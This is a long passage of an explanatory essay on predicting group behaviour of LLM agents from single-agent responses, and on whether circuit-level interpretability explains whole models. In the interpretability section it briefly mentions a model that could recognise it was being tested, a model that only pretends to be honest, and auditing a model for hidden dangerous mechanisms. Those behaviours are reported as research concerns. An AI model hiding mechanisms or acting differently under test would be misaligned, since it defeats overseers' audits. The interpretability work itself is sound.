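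In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified an individual preference. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups leaned further the same way. Interaction could also create a preference. In one case, agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African". It could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but for two of the models the groups settled on "her", and for the other two they settled on "his".

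Llama's reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so an experiment with four agents would have given the wrong answer for 24. The outcome became more certain as groups grew. GPT-4o groups chose "African" over "White" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72, 98 and 100 per cent at the next three. The size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

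Luck matters less in larger groups. If each voter has a 52 per cent chance of choosing one of two words, the other word gets a majority in about 42 per cent of groups of 25, but in only about 0.003 per cent of groups of 10,000. Similarly, a few lucky early matches can decide which word wins a small naming game. In a large game they cancel out, and small asymmetries in how agents respond to their records decide the winner.

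### Groups that get stuck

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. The groups usually had 50 agents. Software repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the current opinions of all the others, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

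For almost every model and pair, one formula fitted the probability that an agent would choose opinion A:

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B. The conformity term β measures how strongly answers follow the majority. When β is zero, every answer is equally likely to be A or B. The bias term h measures the model's own leaning, and is positive if that leaning is towards A.

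Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69 per cent of the time. If 94 per cent of the group supports B, the same agent chooses A only 6 per cent of the time, which is just enough to keep support for B at 94 per cent. The group can therefore stay with an opinion that its members would mostly reject if the others were evenly divided. This can happen only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough:

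|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − arctanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β

When β is 2, the limit is about 0.27. With Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition, compared with about 60 per cent for a small version of Gemini and 30 per cent for a small version of ChatGPT's model.

Gemma groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 90 per cent started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" moved to renewable energy from every starting point. De Marzo and colleagues also took 20 random pairs of opinions for each model and started groups with 95 per cent holding the disfavoured opinion. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs where groups stayed with that opinion from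 those where they returned to the favoured one.

The stuck groups are "misaligned" only in the sense that their opinion differs from the one they would choose after an even start. Neither opinion need be wrong. The agents saw only a list of other agents' opinions, which may have encouraged them to conform. Five wordings of the prompt gave similar curves for the three models checked, but these results don't show what agents would do if they could hear arguments.

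De Marzo and colleagues present their results as a warning against relying on tests of individual agents. Yet they identified which pairs groups could get stuck on by using a curve that describes how one agent answers.

### How mean-field theory works

They did this with mean-field theory, which replaces the particular agents around each agent with an average. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure how likely one agent is to choose A for each possible division of the group.
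2. Pick a starting division and read the probability of A from the curve.
3. Assume that the group is large enough for luck to cancel out, so that this probability is also the share of agents that now choose A.
4. Put the new division into the curve, and repeat until it stops changing.

With β at 2 and h at 0.2, a group that starts with 65 per cent support for B moves to 60 per cent, then 50, 31, 9 and 2, and settles at 1. A group that starts at 80 per cent moves to 83, then 86 and 89, and settles at 94. The dividing line is just over 71 per cent. In a real group of 50 that starts near this line, whether support rises or falls may depend on chance.

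The curve itself may depend on the size of the group. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that for most models β falls once groups are large enough. Complete agreement meanwhile gets harder. When everyone agrees and the model has no bias, each agent asked has a chance of about e^(−2β) of dissenting, so a group of N agents expects fewer than one dissenter only if:

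β > ln(N) / 2

That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Groups of Llama 3 70B no longer reached agreement in a reasonable time at about 30 agents, and groups of GPT-4o at about 80. A curve measured in a group of 20 could therefore give the wrong prediction for a group of 200.

Flint and colleagues applied mean-field theory to agents with memory. They divided the population by record instead of by opinion, and let x_k be the share of agents with record k:

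change in x_k = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i will have record k after it meets an agent with record j. The sums count agents that arrive at record k, and −x_k counts those that leave it. Every P_k comes from probabilities measured on a single agent. The solutions matched simulations of large groups, including the unusual cases of "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", on which large Llama groups never agreed. An agent's answers to all possible records are therefore a good guide to the group, although the same researchers showed that its first answer is a poor one.

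### Two sharers among ten contacts, or twenty among a hundred

On a social network, an agent may see only what the accounts it follows have done. Baumann and Starnini placed 1,000 agents on each of three kinds of network. Two had random links, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts but a few had more than 100. Every agent ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model.

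At the start, a few agents chosen at random share a political post. Each time more of an agent's contacts share it, the software tells the agent how many have and asks whether it will share too, yes or no, even if it has said no before. Two of the four posts are about migration, one is about defunding the police, and one reads "Everybody should have the right to own a gun."

Baumann and Starnini also queried a single agent 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, which took about two million queries per post. An agent with 2 sharers among its 10 contacts shared the post at most 1 per cent of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. The model's answer therefore depends on the numbers of sharers and contacts as well as the fraction who share, though the reason cannot be determined from these measurements.

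An agent with many contacts also gets more chances to say yes. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing when asked with m sharers among k contacts, the probability that the agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so is:

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Even if f, the chance that an agent shares each time it is asked, were always 5 per cent, an agent asked twice would share at least once about 10 per cent of the time, and an agent asked 20 times about 64 per cent of the time.

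### Why averaging over contacts fails

Earlier studies had measured one response curve and applied it to every agent. To test this shortcut, Baumann and Starnini averaged the curves for every number of contacts found in each network. In the network with a few very well-connected agents, those with ten or more contacts were only 11 per cent of the population but had 94 per cent of the weight in the average. These agents respond to a smaller fraction of sharers among their contacts, so the averaged curve greatly overstated how readily the population shares. It implied that a post would spread widely from almost no initial sharers, but in the actual populations, 6 to 15 per cent of agents had to share it at the start before it reached half the network.

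This average is crude because it gives each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents have that number. But weighting the curves by the number of agents, or by how often a cascade reached them, still left an average error of at least about 3 percentage points for every post and network.

For the post about guns, averaging produced the opposite error on the sparsest network. An agent with one sharer among its three contacts shared this post 82 per cent of the time, but shared each of the other posts at most 23 per cent of the time. The averaged curve gave a rate of 45 per cent for the gun post.

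A simplified network shows why this matters. Suppose every agent has three contacts. An agent that shares a post because of one contact exposes the other two to it, so the average number of new sharers it produces is:

2 × 0.82 = 1.64

Each generation of sharers is larger than the last, so the post spreads. With the averaged figure of 45 per cent, each sharer leads to an average of only 0.9 new sharers, so the cascade dies out. The averaged curve failed to predict what happened in the actual population, where the gun post reached half of the agents when only about 3 per cent shared it at the start.

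Mean-field theory can avoid both errors by keeping a separate curve for each number of contacts. It uses q, the probability that a link leads to an agent that has shared. For an agent with a given number of contacts, q determines the probability that none, one, two or more of them have shared, and the measured curve gives the agent's probability of sharing in each case. These probabilities are combined and then averaged over the agents at the ends of links to give a new value of q. An agent with ten contacts counts ten times in this average because ten links lead to it. The calculation repeats until q stops changing.

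Responses measured in context predicted well how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that they expected this, since they had measured the response to every possible combination of the post and two numbers, which were all their agents saw. The failure of the averaged curve is more informative, because it shows how much accuracy a prediction can lose by omitting just one of those numbers. However, the post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, and on the two random networks the averaged curve came closer to the result.

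### When agents keep the same neighbours

The mean-field theory of the naming game assumes that agents meet partners at random. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the responses Flint and colleagues had measured to test what happens when agents keep the same contacts. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair on which every group agreed, the same word won most runs on every network.

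Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Large groups always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but when each agent had four fixed contacts, "he" won 95 per cent of runs with 10,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Fixed contacts also let Llama groups agree on "old" or "young", which large groups never did when everyone could meet. The agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the contacts before each meeting.

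Agents that keep the same neighbours build up related records, which a calculation misses if it treats each partner as a random draw. But the simulations used only single-agent responses and a list of links, so the parts and their connections still determined the result. Someone may have to run the system to learn the outcome, as with the R-pentomino in the Game of Life.

### What the predictions require

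Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in how they test the single agent. Its answer to a prompt that mentions no other agents predicts the group's behaviour poorly, but its answers in the situations it will meet in the group can predict that behaviour very well. This fits Richard Levins's advice to measure the parts of an evolved system within that system. A shared name is an emergent property, but in these experiments it can be predicted using a rule for how the agents' behaviour combines.

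As in dimensional analysis, the investigator must know what to measure. Baumann and Starnini knew what their agents responded to because they had written the whole prompt. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) likewise argues that whether a calculation that takes little compute can replace a full simulation depends on what each agent perceives.

Measuring every situation soon becomes impossible. Two words and five remembered turns give 1,365 possible records, but the ten letters of the original naming game give about 10 billion. Agents that read long messages face far more. Researchers then have to measure some situations, fit a formula to the results, and hope it holds for the rest.

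In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how opinions change in groups of 32 agents that had different personas or areas of expertise and exchanged written messages for eight rounds. Their formula gave friendly and unfriendly contacts different influence. On new questions, it predicted agents' next opinions with an accuracy of 75 to 86 per cent, on a measure where assuming that no agent ever changes sides scores 50 per cent. Given only the initial opinions, it scored 61 to 77 per cent over all eight rounds. A mean-field version that ignored who was connected to whom did worse. The formula also worked for a group of 64 that combined GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it does not require identical models.

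However, El and colleagues fitted their formula to agents that were already interacting, so their result is weaker evidence that a group can be predicted from a single agent. Identical groups also often ended differently when run again, so the formula was better at predicting how common each kind of outcome would be than at predicting a particular group's outcome. Better predictions of each agent's next step don't guarantee a better prediction of the group either. Itkin (2026) explains in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* that each predicted opinion becomes an input to the next prediction, so errors can spread.

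Most of the other experiments used copies of one model, which may have made their groups unusually easy to predict. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of similar agents tend to settle into predictable states, while varied agents can amplify one another's differences. Granovetter's crowd, in which replacing one person stopped a riot, is an extreme example. The agents in the experiments also had only a few fixed options. An agent that writes software or negotiates a contract can do so many things that no table of probabilities could list them all.

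### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, lets researchers observe agents outside experiments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses posts and comments from about 185,000 active agents and finds many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. Researchers can infer little about the individual agents from such patterns. In experiments on cooperation, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that groups of agents could reproduce human levels of cooperation even though the individual agents did not make decisions as people do.

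The platform's cascades are more comparable to Baumann and Starnini's work. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identified 10,323 of them, mostly repeated phrases and memes. Agents were more likely to adopt something the more often they had seen it, but each exposure raised the odds by less than the one before. This is weaker evidence of influence than an experiment would provide, because agents that often saw a phrase may have had other reasons to use it.

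Other evidence suggests that Moltbook's agents influence one another very little. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the agents interacted a lot but hardly changed their behaviour, and that no agent stayed central for long. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), votes carried little information and agents rarely argued, but strict new rules in their instructions changed their behaviour overnight.

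If that is right, a tester could predict much of what happens on Moltbook by giving single agents the platform's instructions, with little need to model how they respond to one another. The prediction would hold only until someone changed the instructions. None of these four studies tested Moltbook's agents individually and then used the results to forecast the platform's behaviour, so they do not show whether the methods that worked in simulations would work there.

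## Does explaining one behaviour of a model explain the model?

Researchers have even better access to the inside of a language model than to a group of agents. They can read every number in the network, stop it at any step and change whatever they like. But they usually explain one behaviour at a time, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right name. These explanations can add up to an explanation of the model only if the model divides into parts that do much the same thing whatever the rest is doing, as the rooms in Simon's nearly decomposable building do for the first few hours.

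Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP block, a group of neurons that processes the information at each position. Every head and block reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it. The outputs add up, like Mill's forces, but their effects on the final answer do not simply add, because a later block's response is not proportional to the total it reads.

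### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of connected components inside a neural network that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on one task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way to find one. The researcher chooses a task and writes several hundred prompts for it. In one popular task, the prompt says that Mary and John went to a shop and ends with "John gave an apple to", so the next word should be "Mary". Each prompt is paired with a similar one that has a different right answer, such as a sentence in which Mary gives the apple.

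The researcher then scores every connection between components. The direct method is to run the model on the original prompt, give one connection the value it had on the twin, and see how far the model's preference for "Mary" falls. This takes a separate run for each connection, so researchers often use an approximation:

effect ≈ (value on the twin − value on the original) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the preference for "Mary" changes with the value. If the value falls from 2 to 0.5 and each unit adds 0.4 to the preference, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4, or −0.6. The researcher averages the scores over all the prompts and keeps the few per cent of connections with the highest scores. Rai and colleagues mostly keep 5 per cent.

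To check the result, the researcher gives all the other connections their values from the twin prompts and calculates the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that it reproduces:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the twin's answer. G is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every connection set to its value on the twin. If m is 5 for G, 3 for C and −5 for ∅, the faithfulness is 8/10, or 0.8. It can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, and it can be negative.

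This procedure measures each connection's effect inside the running model, but testing connections one at a time can miss interactions. If either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, changing only one has no effect, so both score about zero even though the model needs at least one of them.

### Coarse parts and fine parts

The result also depends on which parts the researcher starts with. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks in five models, first using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, then single neurons.

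The circuits of heads and blocks varied little between examples of the same task. Parts that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up about 89 per cent of a typical example's circuit. But these circuits also varied little between tasks, and disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. The circuits of neurons were more specific to each task, since disabling them did far more damage to their own task, but they varied much more between examples. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit.

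Those figures come from one scoring method. A second method gave a similar pattern, with a somewhat larger gap of 5.4 points for heads and blocks, but its circuits often contained different parts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Richard Levins warned that in an evolved system it may be hard even to decide what the parts are, and a trained network seems to be such a system.

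### Attribution graphs

Single neurons are poor parts to study because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over several. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced the neurons with "features", the units of a second network trained to imitate the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. The second network has many more units than the model has neurons in those blocks, but only a few are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. The largest such network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

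When Ameisen and colleagues substituted the imitation for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of a varied set of prompts. So for each prompt they study, they add a correction for everything the features miss, and they copy the attention pattern, which determines how information moves between tokens, from the original model. The adjusted network then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of how the adjusted network's features contribute to one another and to the answer.

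Each graph is local to one prompt, because another prompt would need different corrections and a different attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point. For example, the line 10 + (x − 100)/20 closely approximates the square root of x near x = 100. At x = 104 it gives 10.2, close to the true value of 10.198, but at x = 400 it gives 25, while the true value is 20.

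The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Researchers usually prune it to about a tenth of its features and other nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent.

### From Dallas to Austin, and from "grab it" to "rabbit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the same group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

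An attribution graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku works out the state first. It also shows that features found on one prompt can do the same job in another.

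The evidence of planning mentioned earlier comes from their study of poetry. They asked Haiku for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words that led up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time.

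Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the imitation of it may have had no feature for the planned word. One clear case refutes the claim that a next-word predictor cannot plan, but it doesn't show how often Haiku plans, or whether it plans essays or computer programs the same way.

### The prompts where the method worked

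Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs" and a "biased sample". The bias matters because the method fails on particular kinds of prompt. For instance, it does not explain why the model's attention goes where it does. When Haiku correctly answered B to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model marked B as the right option, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. On a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused, the corrections outweighed the features, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

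Studying more prompts in the same way would not remove this bias, just as collecting more responses did not fix the Facebook vaccine survey. It is especially important for anyone who hopes to use these methods to show that a model is safe. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the method would expose it a quarter of the time. If the auditor looks and finds nothing, the chance falls only to:

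(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 0.077, or about 8 per cent

Lindsey and colleagues likewise think that a failure to find problems with their present methods would be only very modest evidence of safety.

Some features work in a surprising range of contexts. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active when Haiku predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

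Other features are much narrower than they look. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature active on all of them. Other groups have since applied the method to open models. Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, reports that they reproduced many of the original findings, again with some pieces missing.

### Variants of the same task

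Rai and colleagues tested how far a circuit found on one version of a task applies to another. They used four tasks and three models, and varied each task's wording, complexity or subject matter. A circuit "transferred" if it was about as faithful on the second version as a circuit found on that version. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was too large to be noise.

| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
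|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who received something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In the box task, a prompt lists which object is in each box and then asks about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, even though both kinds of question look like the same task to a person.

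The totals don't estimate how often circuits transfer in general, because the researchers chose the variants and 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box task. Transfer in only one direction is also ambiguous. One version may need everything the other needs and more, or the two may use different mechanisms that partly overlap.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a high faithfulness score can contain more than one mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found using an equal mix of both sets of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuits. Nearly all its connections came from those two circuits, with 15 per cent found only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit,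 and 28 per cent in both.

This can happen because faithfulness measures whether a circuit is enough to do the task, so a mixture of mechanisms can pass, just as a car engine and a boat engine bolted together could drive both vehicles. To avoid such mixtures, Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar patterns of scores, then look for a circuit in each group. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and Rohr (2026) traced single prompts from the Mary and John task and also found that they fell into groups with different mechanisms. When they tried the task in four languages, the model often used the same components but passed different signals between them.

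### Seventy-five circuits, one computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report a different result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied one simple task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training text. For each of five small models, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which gave 75 circuits.

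The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger, but the models did not seem to have separate machinery for the two. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most bands shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between runs with rare and common tokens without disrupting the computation.

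Bayat Makou and colleagues think the differences arise because the models have redundant routes. The search removes connections one by one, and when either of two routes is enough, a tiny difference can determine which one it keeps. Even repeated searches with tokens from the same band gave different circuits.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, separate groups of components carried out the two rules, and the tests distinguished them. The tests could still have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points in accuracy, or differences inside a component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

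These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed what the model had to keep track of, such as the number of people or the position of the object, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only token frequency. The most similar task in the two studies is continuing a repeated sequence, and on that task Rai and colleagues' circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs. Their data also confirm that the overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions.

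A good circuit for one version of a task may not cover the next version, but finding a different circuit there doesn't prove that the mechanism is different. Running each circuit on the other version's prompts gives much better evidence than comparing diagrams. The test has to keep only the connections in the circuit. Many studies also keep every other outgoing connection from the circuit's components, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

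### Full understanding or tested usefulness

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole models. At the end of 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its main aim. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and judge its methods by "proxy tasks", which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

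Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, another way to extract features from a model. The team improved the autoencoders' scores for reconstructing the model's activity, but could not tell how much a better score mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team expected a classifier built from these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but on the whole it did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda prefers work like Anthropic's on a model that could recognise tests, where a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity was more effective than complex methods.

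Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step, instead of printing a few values and guessing. Full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from present ones.

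Gao points to progress as well. A 2022 circuit for the Mary and John task had more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLP blocks. His group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. But it trained those models specially to have few connections, so the result is weaker evidence that ordinary models can be explained. Gao also says that all existing methods score zero on the strictest tests of understanding yet devised.

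Gao's aim faces a serious difficulty. To be certain about even one behaviour, a researcher has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model would change the answer, which could mean examining the whole model. Researchers might also find a good explanation for every small group of prompts but no way to combine those explanations.

Nanda's approach does not require the model to divide neatly, because a method can be useful without a complete explanation. But success on a proxy task is also local evidence, since it applies to similar tasks and models, and Gao is worried about dissimilar ones. The results on transfer support Nanda's caution about existing circuits but don't show that a better way to divide a model is impossible.

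Some findings may carry over to new models better than others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token. He compared nine versions of each of four small models, with each version trained from different random starting values. The heads appeared at around the same point in training, after roughly a thousand steps, but their positions in the network were less consistent. Someone who has studied one of these models can therefore be fairly confident that the others will develop such heads, but less confident about where.

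### Dividing the weights

A model's activity changes with every prompt, but its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Several researchers therefore hope that dividing up the weights will give descriptions that hold across prompts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They try to find a split in which the model needs only a few pieces for any one prompt.

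They also require the model's output to stay nearly the same when someone removes any combination of the unneeded pieces, including the combination most likely to change it. Suppose two pieces push the answer in opposite directions with equal force, like the stream and the drain in Mill's reservoir. Removing both would leave the answer unchanged, so a simple test would suggest that the model needs neither. Removing only one would change the answer and show that both were active.

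This condition lets researchers combine explanations. If a prompt needs 20 pieces, those 20 have to be enough whichever other pieces remain, so keeping them together with the 20 for another prompt gives a set that works for both. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a short announcement, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that choosing the most damaging removals was important for identifying which pieces the model really used. They think this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of other subnetworks.

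Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. But the model has only four layers and 67 million weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many weights. The researchers also assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They acknowledge that without this kind of modularity, nobody could divide a network into separate working parts.

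*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) similarly divides GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, into 442,368 pieces. These include the main parts of the known circuit for the Mary and John task and the connections between them, although some mechanisms remain mixed together. Recovering a known circuit is a useful check, but finding an unknown one and confirming it by other means would be a harder test.

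Another approach is to combine attribution graphs for many phrasings of the same question. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) separates features whose activity is stable across phrasings from those whose activity varies. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) gives each feature an average score over the phrasings:

average = ((s₁^ρ + s₂^ρ + … + s_m^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

Here s₁ is the feature's score on the first phrasing, and m is the number of phrasings. Setting ρ to ½ favours features that recur, and setting it to 2 favours features that matter a lot on a few phrasings. A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings averages 1 either way. A feature that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the other three averages 0.25 with ρ at ½ and 2 with ρ at 2. The method also discards features that push in different directions on different phrasings, so the remaining features are bound to look consistent. The result still describes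 how the model handles a single fact.

According to a summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic claimed in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. If this is right, it describes how the whole model is organised, and researchers who trace one task at a time could easily miss it.

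### Predicting prompts that nobody has traced

An explanation of a model should help people predict what it will do on prompts they have not examined. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. The median model got 87 per cent right in digits, but only 36 per cent in English words, 18 per cent in Spanish and 7 per cent in Italian.

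For each model, the researchers found the circuit for sums in digits and measured how strongly it contributed when the model worked on sums in words. The model almost always got the sum wrong when the circuit contributed very little, but still often failed when it contributed more, so the circuit predicted failure better than success. In one model, they compared the circuit with a simpler predictor, the model's uncertainty about its next token. The two predicted about equally well in English, and uncertainty was clearly better in Spanish and Italian, but the circuit added some information in all three languages.

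A larger test could start with prompts drawn at random from a model's ordinary use. Researchers would explain the model's answers to as many prompts as they could in one half. They would then predict how the model would answer the other half, and how those answers would change if someone disabled or swapped particular parts of it. They would have to count every prompt, including those they could not explain, and compare their predictions with those of someone who had seen only the model's answers to similar prompts. If looking inside the model gave no advantage on the new prompts, the explanations would describe separate behaviours and not the model as a whole.

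The researchers could also count how many new pieces each batch of prompts required. If the pieces from the first thousand prompts explained most of the next thousand, and later prompts added fewer and fewer, they could reasonably expect that the list could eventually cover the model. If each thousand prompts needed about as many new pieces as the last, tracing behaviours one at a time would never produce a complete explanation. Before counting a piece as new, the researchers would need to try replacing it with pieces they already had, since two pieces that look different may have the same function.

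## Do patterns seen in small models and short tests hold for large models in wide use?

No matter how many prompts researchers explain, the next batch may surprise them. An extreme example from number theory is a pattern that holds in every case anyone has computed but is false in general. The logarithmic integral, li(x), is a smooth formula that estimates the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 130 too many. Below a trillion, it gives about 38,000 too many. Mathematicians have checked that it is too high for every x from 2 up to 10¹⁹.

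But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the number of primes eventually exceeds the formula's estimate, and that the larger of the two then switches infinitely often. The first known switch is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, though there may be an earlier one. At size x, the formula usually overestimates by about √x / ln x, but the true count also fluctuates in many overlapping waves. These mostly cancel, and the count exceeds the estimate only when enough of them peak together. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, assuming two conjectures about the waves, that this happens at only about one in four million sizes, if sizes are picked evenly on a logarithmic scale. Small numbers are therefore a poor guide to large ones, and even a fairly large random sample of sizes would probably miss the exceptions.

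People who build language models have both problems. They train small models to forecast how large ones will perform, and they run thousands of tests on a model that people may use billions of times.

### A formula for prediction error

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of 2.3. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 10 in this case.

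In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls very regularly as models grow. Their scaling law, a formula fitted to measurements at several sizes, was:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

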